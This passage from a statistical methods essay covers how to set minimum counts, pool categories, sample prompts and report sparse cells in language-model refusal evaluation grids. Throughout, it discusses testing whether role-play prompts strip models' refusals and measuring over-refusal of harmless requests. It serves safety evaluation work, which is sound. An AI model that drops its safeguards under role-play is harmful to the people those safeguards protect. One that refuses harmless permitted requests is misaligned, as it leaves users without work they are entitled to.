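That decision makes sense. The evaluator has good evidence that the model refuses fewer than one in 65 of these requests, which is enough for most purposes. The extra 460 prompts made the rate publishable, but they didn't make a fall in refusals any easier to detect, because the cell still has only two refusals. If a role-play removed both, McNemar's test would give p = 0.5, the same as for 2 in 40.

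Parker and colleagues make the same distinction. Their standard has no minimum number of events, because a percentage based on very few can still be useful. They add that a statistical comparison between groups does require a minimum if it relies on the normal approximation, but they don't set one.

Cells like this are common. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) rechecked a set of harmless requests they had sent to eight models that read both images and text. They tested each model with seven combinations of added safety measures, such as a prompt telling the model to consider possible harm, which gave 56 cells of 500 responses each. They estimate about 138 refusals in total, an average of two or three per cell. The estimated overall refusal rate of 0.52% is useful, but they warn against interpreting differences between cells that rest on a few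 refusals.

### The federal rule for rates and counts

A second NCHS standard, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023), covers figures such as deaths per 100,000 people and hospital visits per 100 people. The agency now suppresses these figures if they are based on fewer than 10 events or if the relative width of their confidence interval is more than 160%.

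The standard has no test for absolute width because these rates have no fixed upper limit. One person can visit a hospital several times, and a rate's value depends on whether it is expressed per 1,000 or per 100,000 people. For a simple count of deaths, the second condition, the 160% limit on relative width, adds no further restriction because 10 events already give a relative width of about 136%. The limit matters for figures adjusted for age or estimated from surveys. In simulations of one survey, meeting it took as many as 30 events.

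The threshold of ten events is a compromise, based on custom as well as mathematics. The agency previously required 20 events for birth and death rates. For health care surveys, it required 30 observations and marked estimates as unreliable if the relative standard error was above 30%. The new rule suppresses counts of nine or fewer. A simple count of nine has a relative standard error of 33%, so the agency chose a threshold close to its old 30% limit.

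Each response either is or isn't a refusal, so a refusal rate is a proportion and the 2017 standard is the closer match. The 2023 standard is a useful precedent for setting a minimum refusal count. It would reject 2 refusals in 500, which the 2017 standard accepts.

### Small counts and privacy

Health departments often suppress any count below ten, in large part to protect privacy, so the practice does not establish ten as a general statistical standard. Washington State Department of Health's *Department of Health Agency Standards for Reporting Data with Small Numbers* (2018) requires staff to suppress counts from one to nine because a neighbour might be able to work out who the people are. The Arkansas Department of Health's *ADH Small Numbers Standards* (2025) includes the same rule. Washington staff must sometimes suppress other cells too, so that nobody can recover the missing number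 by subtraction.

None of this applies to a refusal grid, since a model's refusals to test prompts don't identify anyone. An evaluator who copied the rule would hide counts that readers could safely see.

The Washington State Department of Health treats reliability separately, and its advice on it is optional. It advises staff to mark a rate as unstable if its relative standard error is 25% or more, which for a simple count corresponds to 16 events. Each programme can choose a higher limit at which to suppress the rate. The department also lists limits used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the parent body of NCHS. The cancer registry programme suppresses rates based on fewer than 16 events, while the environmental health network shows rates based on six or more and marks the less reliable ones. One set of insurance tables suppresses estimates only when the relative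 standard error is above 50%, which for a simple count means fewer than four events. The department concludes that there is "no single national standard", so anyone building a refusal grid has to choose a limit.

### A rule for refusal grids

The main idea of the rule proposed below is to judge each use of a cell separately. *VISTA* did this informally when it published refusal rates for all six models but described the refusals of only two.

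| Use of the cell | Minimum | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a refusal rate | 30 different prompts, and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval less than 30 points wide | The 2017 federal standard, without its relative-width test |
| Testing for a fall in refusals | 10 different prompts refused at baseline, or more if the correction for multiple tests requires it | Proposed here, with the 2023 federal standard as a precedent |
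| Reporting the share of refusals lost, or sorting refusals by type | 30 different prompts refused | Proposed here, by applying the federal minimum of 30 to the refusals |
| Attributing a low rate to the developer's policy | A passed positive control in the same category | Proposed here |

If a cell misses the minimum for a refusal rate, the rate should still appear as a count with an interval, but with a warning and outside any ranking. Any other statistic should appear only if the cell meets the minimum for that statistic.

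The proposal drops the relative-width test because the test would hide almost every low refusal rate in a small grid. Printing the interval works better because a reader who sees "5%, interval 0.6% to 16.9%" can tell that the rate is low and that its exact value is uncertain.

A single test for a fall in refusals needs at least six baseline refusals, and each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories needs at least 11 after a Bonferroni correction. Ten is enough for a single test but reliably detects only large effects. If a role-play removes each refusal with probability 80% and causes no new ones, a single test with ten baseline refusals has a 97% chance of detecting the fall. If the probability is 50%, the chance is only 38%, so an evaluator who cares about effects of that size should set the minimum at 15 or more. Testing for a rise requires no baseline minimum.

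The minimum for describing refusals is higher because the refusals become the denominator. If 15 of 30 refusals contain an apology, the confidence interval for that share runs from 31% to 69%, which is a rough estimate. With an even split, it takes about 50 refusals to make the interval narrower than 30 points.

A positive control is needed only in categories where refusals are rare. In the weapons category, the 38 refusals already show that some safeguard is working. The evaluator should set the pass mark before running the control, for example at the 95% refusal rate that Weidener and colleagues expected. The evaluator should also report a failed control, since it may be the first sign of a missing safeguard.

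All the minimums count different prompts, because repeated responses to one prompt carry less information. The federal standard usually accounts for this with the effective sample size, but that can't be calculated when every response is the same, so the agency uses the raw number of observations instead. That is too lenient for a refusal grid. Suppose a model is given 15 prompts five times each and refuses every time. If all 75 responses are counted, the interval is 4.8 points wide and the result would go to a reviewer. If only the 15 prompts are counted, the interval is 21.8 points wide and the cell fails the minimum of 30.

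Under the proposed rule, the top four rows of the example grid pass the first three conditions, although self-harm instructions has exactly 30 refusals, the minimum for the third. The bottom two rows pass only the first. The professional advice cell, like a cell with 2 refusals in 500, can therefore be scored for its refusal rate but not for how many refusals survive a role-play.

In Jordan's screening, the six models wrote refusals to between one and seven of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, or 0.4% to 2.8%. Each model's overall rate passes easily, but no model has the ten refusals needed to test whether some change reduces them. The ten prompt types within the benchmark don't qualify for anything.

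These minimums account only for chance. The Washington State Department of Health uses a separate explanation for figures that are systematically wrong. In eight counties near the state border, for example, more than 15% of residents' hospital stays are in other states, so Washington's records undercount them. A provider's filter can cause the same kind of error in a refusal grid by blocking requests before the model can refuse them. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, so a cell with this problem is unscorable whatever its refusal count.

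### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

An evaluator who sees the results before choosing the minimum for a category to qualify can also choose the conclusion. For example, if a role-play removes some refusals from two models and the evaluator averages the share lost over the qualifying categories, the choice of minimum can change which model appears to lose the larger share.

| Category | Model A: refusals lost | Model B: refusals lost |
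|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 30 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Second | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Third | 6 of 7 (86%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Average, minimum of 5 refusals | 42% | 30% |
| Average, minimum of 10 refusals | 20% | 30% |

With a minimum of five refusals, Model A's safeguards look more fragile. With a minimum of ten, Model B's do. Both minimums sound reasonable, and someone who preferred one of the models could defend either. (The proposed rule would avoid the problem by reporting a share only for the first category.)

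The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators document and approve their experiments, including draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. For a refusal grid, they would write down the minimum for each use, the definition of refusal, the number of planned tests and the treatment of blank responses. Drafting a table with empty cells is a good check, because evaluators have to decide what they would print in a cell with no refusals.

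The rule can't always be fixed before data collection. Nutfullin and colleagues were rechecking archived responses, in which three models had returned nothing under one prompt format. Before analysing which responses were refusals, they settled on a rule that replaced 21 affected cells with results from a corrected format. This is weaker than preregistration, but it still prevents the refusal results from influencing the choice of cells.

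The rule should also be the same for every model. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had six models answer a questionnaire while playing different people, and checked whether each model's answers were consistent and varied. It excluded the one model that failed, Gemma-3-4B-IT, from the main analysis and reported why. Checking only the models with surprising results would have biased the comparison, even if the check itself was sound.

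The same rule can pass different cells for different models. In the table above, a minimum of ten leaves two categories for Model A and three for Model B. Their averages then cover different requests, so the evaluator should compare the models only on the categories where both qualify. Here that gives averages of 20% and 30%, but it will often exclude the categories where one model's safeguards are weakest.

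Cells close to the minimum also qualify partly by luck, which causes regression to the mean. An evaluator can avoid this by using one baseline run to decide which cells qualify and another to measure the change.

### Testing other thresholds

No calculation justifies a minimum of ten refusals over nine, so evaluators should repeat the analysis with at least one lower and one higher minimum and report which cells and conclusions change. They should choose these alternatives in advance too.

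In the example grid, any minimum from 3 to 30 refusals selects the same rows for testing whether refusals fell, because four rows have at least 30 refusals and the other two have at most two. The minimum for describing refusals is more sensitive to small changes, since raising it from 30 to 31 would exclude the row for self-harm instructions.

The Kazakh results are much more sensitive to the choice of minimum. The three lowest categories all qualify for a test of a fall in refusals if the minimum is five, but none of them qualifies if it is ten. The lower minimum is hard to defend here, because even losing all five family refusals would not be significant. Losing all eight refusals in either of the other two categories would be significant in a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 11 categories raises the number needed to nine. A sensitivity check should include only minimums at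 which the planned test could produce a significant result.

Inconsistent labeling by the judge can also move a cell across the threshold. Nutfullin and colleagues had their judge model label some responses twice. Across 580 pairs of labels from two models, the labels agreed 95% of the time on whether the response was a refusal. But in a subset of 420 pairs from one model, agreement on the rare refusals was only 16%. If labels are this unstable, a cell with ten refusals could easily have five after another round of judging. Someone should confirm the refusals in any cell near the minimum before the evaluator applies the rule.

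### The case against suppression

One objection to suppression is that it discards collected data. Strict rules can waste a lot of it. In one part of *The Illusion of Debiasing*, a model refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items (2.5%). The study excluded any completed questionnaire that was missing too many answers to one group of questions, which removed 5 of the 15. The Washington State Department of Health says that users find tables with many suppressed rows "extremely frustrating", and that a table loses value as more of it is suppressed.

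A more serious objection is that suppression could hide a missing safeguard. Rules based on the refusal count remove the cells with the fewest refusals, including those where a model answers everything. In the biology control, Mistral Large 3 refused one of 75 openly harmful requests. If the evaluator had suppressed every result with fewer than ten refusals, this figure would have disappeared, while the models that refused all 75 would have kept theirs. A developer might even benefit from weak safeguards, because a model that very reliably refuses weapons requests but nothing else could have an excellent average for how often its refusals survive role-play, with all its other categories unscorable.

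These objections are convincing against blanking the whole cell, but much weaker against withholding a single statistic. The evaluator can print the refusal count, the number of prompts and the interval for every cell, and withhold only the share of refusals lost or the breakdown by type. Mistral's result would still appear as 1 of 75, along with the number of prompts, 15. The evaluator would omit a figure such as "100% of refusals lost", because it would rest on one response.

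The Washington State Department of Health's treatment of zeros is a good model for this. Under its flow chart, staff display a zero as both the count and the estimate, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3/*n*. The political persuasion cell would read 0 of 40, with an interval from 0% to 7.5% (the one-sided upper limit from the rule of three). This shows readers that the evaluator tested the category and that refusals there are rare or absent, whereas a blank cell would look the same as an untested category.

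Federal practice has also moved in this direction. Parker (2022) says in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* that the 2017 standard generally led the agency to publish more estimates than its earlier criteria did. The standard also lets analysts show an unreliable estimate in a shorter report, with a footnote, if they can justify it and readers can interpret it properly. The agency uses automatic suppression mainly for large tables without intervals, and most refusal grids are small enough to include intervals.

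Evaluators still have reason to withhold some numbers. People often read the percentage and ignore the interval, and a figure of 100% will probably end up in a summary or ranking without its warning. The Washington State Department of Health advises staff to consider marking unstable rates even when they show intervals, because some readers won't understand the intervals. For a refusal rate, an interval and a warning should be enough, since even 0 of 10 is informative. A share calculated from two refusals gives almost no information about the safeguard, so the evaluator loses very little by leaving it out.

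## Getting more information about a sparse cell

The professional advice row of the example grid has 2 refusals in 40 prompts. That is enough to report a rate, but the proposed minimum for testing whether a role-play removes refusals is ten. An evaluator who needs that test can collect more data, borrow information from other categories or replace the yes-or-no label with a finer score. Collecting more data is the most reliable option and usually the most expensive.

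### Writing more prompts

When refusals are rare, the number in a sample of n prompts approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, where p is the true refusal rate. The chance of getting fewer than ten is

P(fewer than 10) = e^(−λ) × ( 1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9! )

Setting this to 10% and solving numerically gives λ = 14.2, so a 90% chance of at least ten refusals requires 14.2/p prompts. A sample sized to average ten refusals would fall short 46% of the time. The same calculation works for other minimums.

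| True refusal rate | Prompts for 10 refusals | For 15 refusals | For 30 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 | 400 | 740 |
| 2% | 710 | 1,010 | 1,860 |
| 1% | 1,420 | 2,010 | 3,720 |

The formula needs the true refusal rate, but a sparse cell gives only a rough estimate of it. The interval for 2 refusals out of 40 is 0.6% to 16.9%, so the professional advice row might need anywhere from 80 to 2,300 prompts.

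For most models, writing a thousand different prompts and checking that they belong in the category takes more work than running them. Evaluators often have a language model write the prompts, which tends to produce many versions of the same few requests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts that are close in meaning and gives each group a single success probability. Before looking at the data, the expected number of groups in its statistical model is about half the number of prompts, so 280 generated prompts would be treated as roughly 140 different requests.

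Another temptation is to write harsher prompts, which the model will refuse more often. This changes the category unless the evaluator keeps track of the mix. Suppose 90% of professional advice requests are mild and the model refuses 2% of them, while 10% are severe and it refuses 32%. The overall rate is 5%. A representative sample of 100 prompts would contain about five refusals, but a sample with 50 of each kind would contain about 17. The evaluator can still recover the overall rate by weighting the two groups by their real shares:

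0.9 × 1/50 + 0.1 × 16/50 = 5%

This more than triples the refusal count at no extra cost, if the evaluator can justify the 90/10 split. But 16 of the 17 refusals are of severe requests, so the evaluator would learn little about mild requests from a role-play test on them.

### Spending the extra prompts where they are needed

A two-stage design starts with a small pilot in every category and uses the results to allocate the remaining prompts. The standard method is Neyman allocation, which gives each category a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For refusals, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the category's refusal rate.

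Neyman allocation is unsuitable for getting more information about a sparse cell, because it minimises the error in the overall average. If the six categories in the example grid are equally large and the evaluator has 600 more prompts, Neyman allocation assigns 170 to self-harm instructions, which already has 30 refusals, and 86 to professional advice. Political persuasion gets none, because a pilot with no refusals has an estimated standard deviation of zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which concerns human audits of model outputs, avoids a zero estimate by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot. Political persuasion would then get 39 prompts, which is still far too few to be useful.

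Small pilots also make the method unreliable for its intended purpose. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a more cautious version that assigns prompts one at a time. At each step it draws a plausible variance for every category and picks the category where one more observation would reduce the error most. In a test on real data, its mean squared error was about 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers in each category. The simple two-stage method could be more than ten times less efficient than the ideal allocation when the pilots were sparse. Equal allocation is a sensible default for estimating an average, because the possible gain from the alternatives is small and the possible loss is large.

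An evaluator who wants refusals should instead allocate prompts according to how many more refusals each cell needs. The top four rows already have enough, but professional advice needs eight more. If its true refusal rate is 5%, the Poisson calculation gives about 235 extra prompts for a 90% chance of getting them.

It may seem more efficient to keep adding prompts and stop at the tenth refusal. The trouble is that the last response is then always a refusal, which inflates the plain rate. If the true rate is 5% and the evaluator stops at the first refusal, the observed rate averages about 16%. Stopping at the tenth gives an average of about 5.5%. For a sample that stops at the k-th refusal, on prompt N, the unbiased estimate is

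(k − 1) / (N − 1)

If the tenth refusal comes on prompt 180, the plain rate is 5.6% and the corrected rate is 5.0%. The evaluator should also set a maximum number of prompts, since a model that never refuses would otherwise keep the test running forever. If the test reaches that maximum before the tenth refusal, the plain rate is the right one.

Adding prompts only to the cells with low counts causes a milder version of the same bias. The extra data corrects pilot estimates that were low by chance, but those that were high by chance stay too high. Fixing the size of the second stage in advance and calculating the rate from that stage alone avoids the problem.

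### Sampling each prompt more often

Sampling each prompt repeatedly measures how likely the model is to refuse it. A 5% refusal rate could come from a model that always refuses two of the 40 professional advice prompts and never refuses the rest, or from one that refuses each prompt 5% of the time. With ten responses to each prompt, both models would give about 20 refusals in 400 responses, but the first model's refusals would all come from two prompts and the second's from about 16.

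Sixteen prompts that the model sometimes refuses are enough for a test based on each prompt's average, but two are not, however many times the model refuses them. The test also requires the evaluator to measure the baseline again after choosing the prompts.

In practice, similar averages can hide different patterns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, reports tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

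The number of samples needed per prompt depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label of a single response matched the most common label over many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. He recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. These numbers are enough to find a prompt's usual label, but estimating its refusal probability takes many more. Even with 20 samples, the estimate can be imprecise. The model refused one request for a copyrighted passage in 10 of 20 samples, which gives a Wilson interval of 30% to 70%.

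Repeating prompts gives the evaluator no information about requests that aren't in the test. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 40 prompts provide no more information about the category than 80 prompts run once each, however many times the 40 are repeated. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate computers, warns that intervals based only on repeated runs greatly understate the uncertainty because they leave out the differences between scenarios. It recommends a bootstrap that resamples the scenarios first and then the runs within each one, but this still fails in a cell with no refusals.

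Repeats are enough if the evaluator cares only about those 40 prompts. Keller and colleagues call accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on all similar questions generalised accuracy. Most refusal grids use category names like "weapons", which imply that the results apply to all similar prompts.

Adaptive schemes for choosing which prompts to repeat have the same weakness as Neyman allocation across categories. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes sampling every question a few times and using the remaining samples on the questions with varied results. A prompt that the model refuses 5% of the time has a 77% chance of showing no refusals in five samples, in which case it would get no more samples.

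### Merging categories

The Washington State Department of Health advises staff to combine years or categories when counts are small. For language model benchmarks, however, Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from two sub-tasks can't be treated as draws from one distribution, and that evaluators should analyse each sub-task separately.

The example grid supports their caution. Merging the two sparse rows gives 2 refusals in 80, which narrows the interval for the rate but adds no refusals. Merging professional advice with self-harm instructions gives 32 in 80, which meets every minimum in the proposed rule, but 30 of those refusals concern self-harm. If a role-play removed both professional advice refusals and no others, the merged row would lose 6% of its refusals, and a reader would conclude that the safeguard for professional advice had held.

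Merging categories is easiest to defend when the developer's policy treats them alike and the evaluator planned the merger before seeing the results. Regulated professional advice already combines legal, medical and financial advice, and even this merger could mislead. Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all ten of the SORRY-Bench requests for legal advice. If it had answered ten medical and ten financial requests, its merged refusal rate would have been 33%, while the separate rates would have been 100% for legal advice and 0% for the other two.

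The evaluator should base a merger on the policy and the content of the prompts, and publish the separate counts beside the merged one. Evaluators sometimes justify a merger instead by finding no significant difference between the categories, but sparse cells nearly always give that result. With 40 prompts in each category, even five refusals against none gives a two-sided p-value of 0.055.

### Partial pooling

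A hierarchical model is a compromise between merging categories and keeping them separate. It assumes that the categories' true refusal rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the whole grid, and pulls each category's estimate towards the centre. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. *PEBS* (2026), which applies it to differences between human raters, gives the standard formula:

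estimate = w × (the cell's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the average rate)

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between categories, and V is the sampling variance of the cell's own rate. A small cell has a large V, so its own rate gets a low weight and its estimate moves further towards the average.

Suppose a model's true refusal rates average 60% across categories, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A cell with ten prompts typically has a sampling standard deviation of about 15 points too, so w is one half. A category with 0 refusals in 10 then gets an estimate of

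½ × 0% + ½ × 60% = 30%

The full Bayesian calculation, with a beta distribution for the true rates, gives the same estimate, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%. If the category belongs with the others, this estimate is better than 0%, because a model that refuses 60% of similar requests probably refused none of these ten prompts by chance.

But suppose the developer decided that the model should answer these requests, and its true refusal rate is 1%. The estimate is then 29 points too high, and the interval excludes the true rate, because pooling pulled the estimate towards the average of categories that follow a different policy. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), pooling helps most when a noisy estimate belongs close to the centre, and hurts most when the estimate is already precise or the true value is far from the centre.

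A category drawn from the model's assumed distribution would show no refusals in ten prompts only 0.3% of the time, so this result suggests that the category doesn't belong with the others. More data would correct the estimate, lowering it to 12% after 0 refusals in 40 prompts and to 1.5% after 0 in 400. By then, though, the evaluator would hardly need the pooling.

Medical statisticians have studied a similar case, a drug that works in every group of patients except one. In simulations for *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods* (2026), estimates for whichever group looked worst were substantially less accurate without shrinkage, because a group looks worst partly by chance. One model was slightly better at identifying the group in which the drug failed when it used a prior that leaves room for a few large exceptions (65% of runs) rather than an ordinary normal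 prior (62%). A refusal grid should use the first kind of prior, because developers make exceptions on purpose.

The best-known version for AI testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for hierarchical models and recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two, whereas a plain average over all the questions would be about 78%. In a second demonstration, on a benchmark for AI agents, most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100% across repeated attempts. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability fitted those results better than one that didn't. A model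 of refusals should probably give each prompt its own refusal probability too, because language models usually treat a given prompt consistently.

These demonstrations are about ability, and they don't show how the method treats a category with no events. The settings also need care, because the first demonstration starts by assuming that domains differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. Thousands of answers easily overrode this assumption, but ten refusal prompts wouldn't, so a 0-of-10 cell would end up much closer to the average than in the example above.

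*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap over clusters. Keller and colleagues likewise found that hierarchical models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, with similar central estimates, but required more assumptions. Both properties are useful when the assumptions hold, but the estimate for a sparse category can be stable and have a narrow interval and still be wrong. Evaluators who publish a pooled rate should therefore put the raw count next to it. Pooling also doesn't add refusals, so it can't make a breakdown by type possible.

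### Scores with more than two values

A model may come close to refusing without doing so, and a yes-or-no label throws that information away. One alternative uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The evaluator adds up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and converts the total P to log-odds:

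score = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose P is 0.2% for a professional advice prompt and a role-play lowers it to 0.02%. The model will almost certainly answer both times, so the refusal count won't change, but the score falls from −6.2 to −8.5. Every prompt gets a score, even in a cell with no refusals, and each score takes only one pass through the model. The evaluator needs access to token probabilities, which open models provide and many commercial services don't.

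The score measures how likely the model is to start a response in a certain way, which can differ greatly from how likely it is to refuse. A response that begins "I" may continue "I can't" or "I can help". Like phrase matching, the score is wrong for models that open with a refusal phrase and then answer, or that decline conversationally. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the refusal or answer may not begin until hundreds of tokens later. The score also doesn't capture blocks by a provider's filter. Sampling full responses can show whether prompts with higher scores produce more refusals, but a sparse category has few refusals to check against, and a relationship that holds for weapons may not hold for professional advice.

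Scores based on a model's internal activity have a similar problem. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed four models that handle images and text to refuse questions outside a permitted scope. When only biology was permitted, the models refused at most 3% of questions on other subjects. The researchers argue that because the models hardly ever refused, comparing internal activity with and without the instruction mostly captures the instruction's wording. They instead added a fixed refusal to the input, so that the model had to process one. This gives a cleaner signal of what refusal looks like inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model was close to refusing by itself.

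An ordered set of labels, such as the three that Larsen used, is easier to interpret. Of the four models he tested, Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5%, a gap of 14 points. Gemma also gave more partial answers, 14.4% against 6.5%. Counting refusals and partial answers together narrows the gap to about 6 points.

If eight of the 38 answers in the professional advice row were partial, the model would have held something back in ten responses, enough to test for a fall. A role-play that turned all ten into full answers would give p = 0.002. That would show that the model held back less often, which is a weaker claim than that it stopped refusing. Some of the partial answers may have been good advice with a sensible warning. A ladder also gives judges more borderline cases. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of labels, with a kappa of 0.62.

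### Forecasting refusals that haven't happened yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for forecasting harmful outputs that are too rare to appear in a test but may appear once millions of people use a model. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces such an output, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that among the highest-scoring prompts, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

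In a hypothetical test of 1,000 harmless prompts, the prompt at the top 1% mark has a refusal probability p of 0.1%, and the one at the top 0.1% mark has 1%. The value of −ln p therefore falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5 for a tenfold increase in prompts. If this pattern continues, the highest refusal probability will be about 5% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt among 90,000 would be. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of their experiments used the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little computation but doesn't count other outputs that give the same information. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, with at least 100 responses per prompt.

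Evaluators can also apply the method to refusals, to predict whether a model that seems never to refuse harmless requests will refuse some of them when it has many more users. It can also estimate what share of prompts the model would refuse more than, say, half the time. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on refusals, so an evaluator would have to check it in a category where refusals are common enough to count.

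The forecast does little for the usual sparse cell. An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is knowing nothing about a rare danger, but a forecast with that error can't distinguish a refusal rate of 1% from one of 5%. It also produces no refusals to describe or to test under a role-play. Sampling each of 1,000 prompts 100 times takes 100,000 responses, and in most cases it would be better to generate those responses from new prompts.

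### What to try first, and when to stop

An evaluator who needs only the refusal rate often doesn't need more data, because 2 refusals in 40 prompts, reported with an uncertainty interval, may be enough. More data is also unnecessary if the model answered the category's positive controls, which it should have refused, because the main finding is then that the safeguard is missing.

Otherwise, it makes sense to start by sampling about ten responses to each existing prompt, which requires no new writing and shows whether the refusals come from two prompts or many. The second stage is to add a fixed number of new prompts, with extra severe requests if their real share is known. If the cell would need too many prompts, merging it with another may answer a broader question, provided the merger was planned in advance. Partial pooling and graded scores come last because they depend most on assumptions,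 and the evaluator should report both alongside the refusal count as separate measures.

The evaluator should set a maximum number of prompts before starting and stop once the target is clearly out of reach. By the rule of three, the highest plausible refusal rate after zero refusals in n prompts is about 3/n. Even at that rate, a 90% chance of ten refusals requires nearly 5n prompts in total. The political persuasion row, with 0 refusals in 40 prompts, would therefore need at least about 200. If the model refuses none of those 200, the minimum rises to about 950. An evaluator with a limit of 500 prompts should then stop at 200, report 0 of 200 with an upper limit of 1.5%, and declare the cell unscorable for any test that needs refusals.

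## Reporting a grid that has unscorable cells

An evaluator who stops at 0 refusals in 200 prompts can still publish that result. But most grids have room for only one percentage per cell, so readers see either a 0% that looks like any other score or a blank cell that could mean nobody tested the category.

### What each cell should contain

Each cell should show its refusal count, the number of different prompts, a 95% interval and a status. The status lists the uses the cell qualifies for under the rule the evaluator fixed in advance. In the example grid, the professional advice cell would read "2/40 (0.6% to 16.9%), rate only". Readers can work out the percentage from the counts, but 5% alone could mean 2 of 40 or 200 of 4,000.

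The caption should give the test conditions, because developers choose different ones. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, since that covers most usage. When users can turn extended reasoning on or off, Anthropic combines results from both settings; otherwise it tests the only setting available. The two companies' refusal rates may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to their safeguards.

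Current guidance covers some of this. Arawjo notes that guidelines proposed by NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals, but that such calls often don't recommend methods. He also cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. His own software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That limit is sensible for a program, but a published table should still include the counts.

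### Four situations that need different marks

A cell without an ordinary percentage can arise in four ways, and each tells the reader something different about the model.

| Situation | What to print | In a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused none of the prompts | 0/40 (0% to 8.8%) | The scale's colour for 0% |
| There are too few refusals for the statistic | 2/40, "too few" | Hatching |
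| Nobody ran the test | "Not run", with the reason | Plain grey |
| The run failed or is incomplete | "Failed, 31 of 40 judged", with the cause | Grey with a cross |

A measured zero is evidence that refusals are rare, unlike a cell that was never tested. Failed runs may not be random, for example if a filter blocked the most dangerous requests. An evaluator could fix a failed run by repeating it, but a test that produced too few refusals would probably do so again.

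Heat maps easily hide these differences. On a scale from white at 0% to dark red at 100%, a blank cell looks like a measured zero. If the software replaces missing values with zero before drawing the map, even the evaluator may not notice that they were missing.

A heat map of changes also hides the underlying refusal rates. Dahir maps the difference between English and Somali refusal rates by category, an analysis he treats as exploratory. On any such map, a difference of zero has the same colour whether the model refused every prompt in both languages or none in either. In the first case, the safeguard carried over to the second language, while in the second there was nothing to carry over. Printing both counts in each cell, such as "15→1", would distinguish the two cases.

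*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides both a good and a bad example. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse manipulative political requests while still answering factual questions about politics. Their table of training data has separate labels for counts that nobody recorded, counts that don't apply, and counts that they can't calculate because two files don't match row by row, so a reader can tell why each number is missing.

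López-Ávila and colleagues' evaluation code handles judge failures less carefully. If the judge model's output doesn't contain the expected phrase, the code counts the response as a non-refusal and keeps no record of the failure. They disclose this and say they can't recover the affected cases. Even a handful of these errors could matter in a category with few refusals, and the errors can only lower the refusal count.

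### Publishing the counts behind the table

A judge model can also fail to label a response. In Dahir's study, the judge declined to label 34 of the 800 responses because of their content, so he labelled them by hand and published the results. Twelve of the 34 were refusals in English. If his script had counted all 34 as non-refusals, the English refusal rate across the four models would have fallen from 94.8% to 91.8%. He reports the number of failures and how he resolved them, so readers can check that they make little difference to his conclusions.

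Detailed counts also let readers choose a different denominator for the refusal rate. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 25 of the 100 Somali prompts, complied with 4 and gave unclear output on 71. Its refusal rate is 25% of all responses but 86% of those the judge could classify. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 7% and 37%. The first rate measures how often Somali speakers get a clear refusal, while the second is closer to how often the model refuses when its output is usable.

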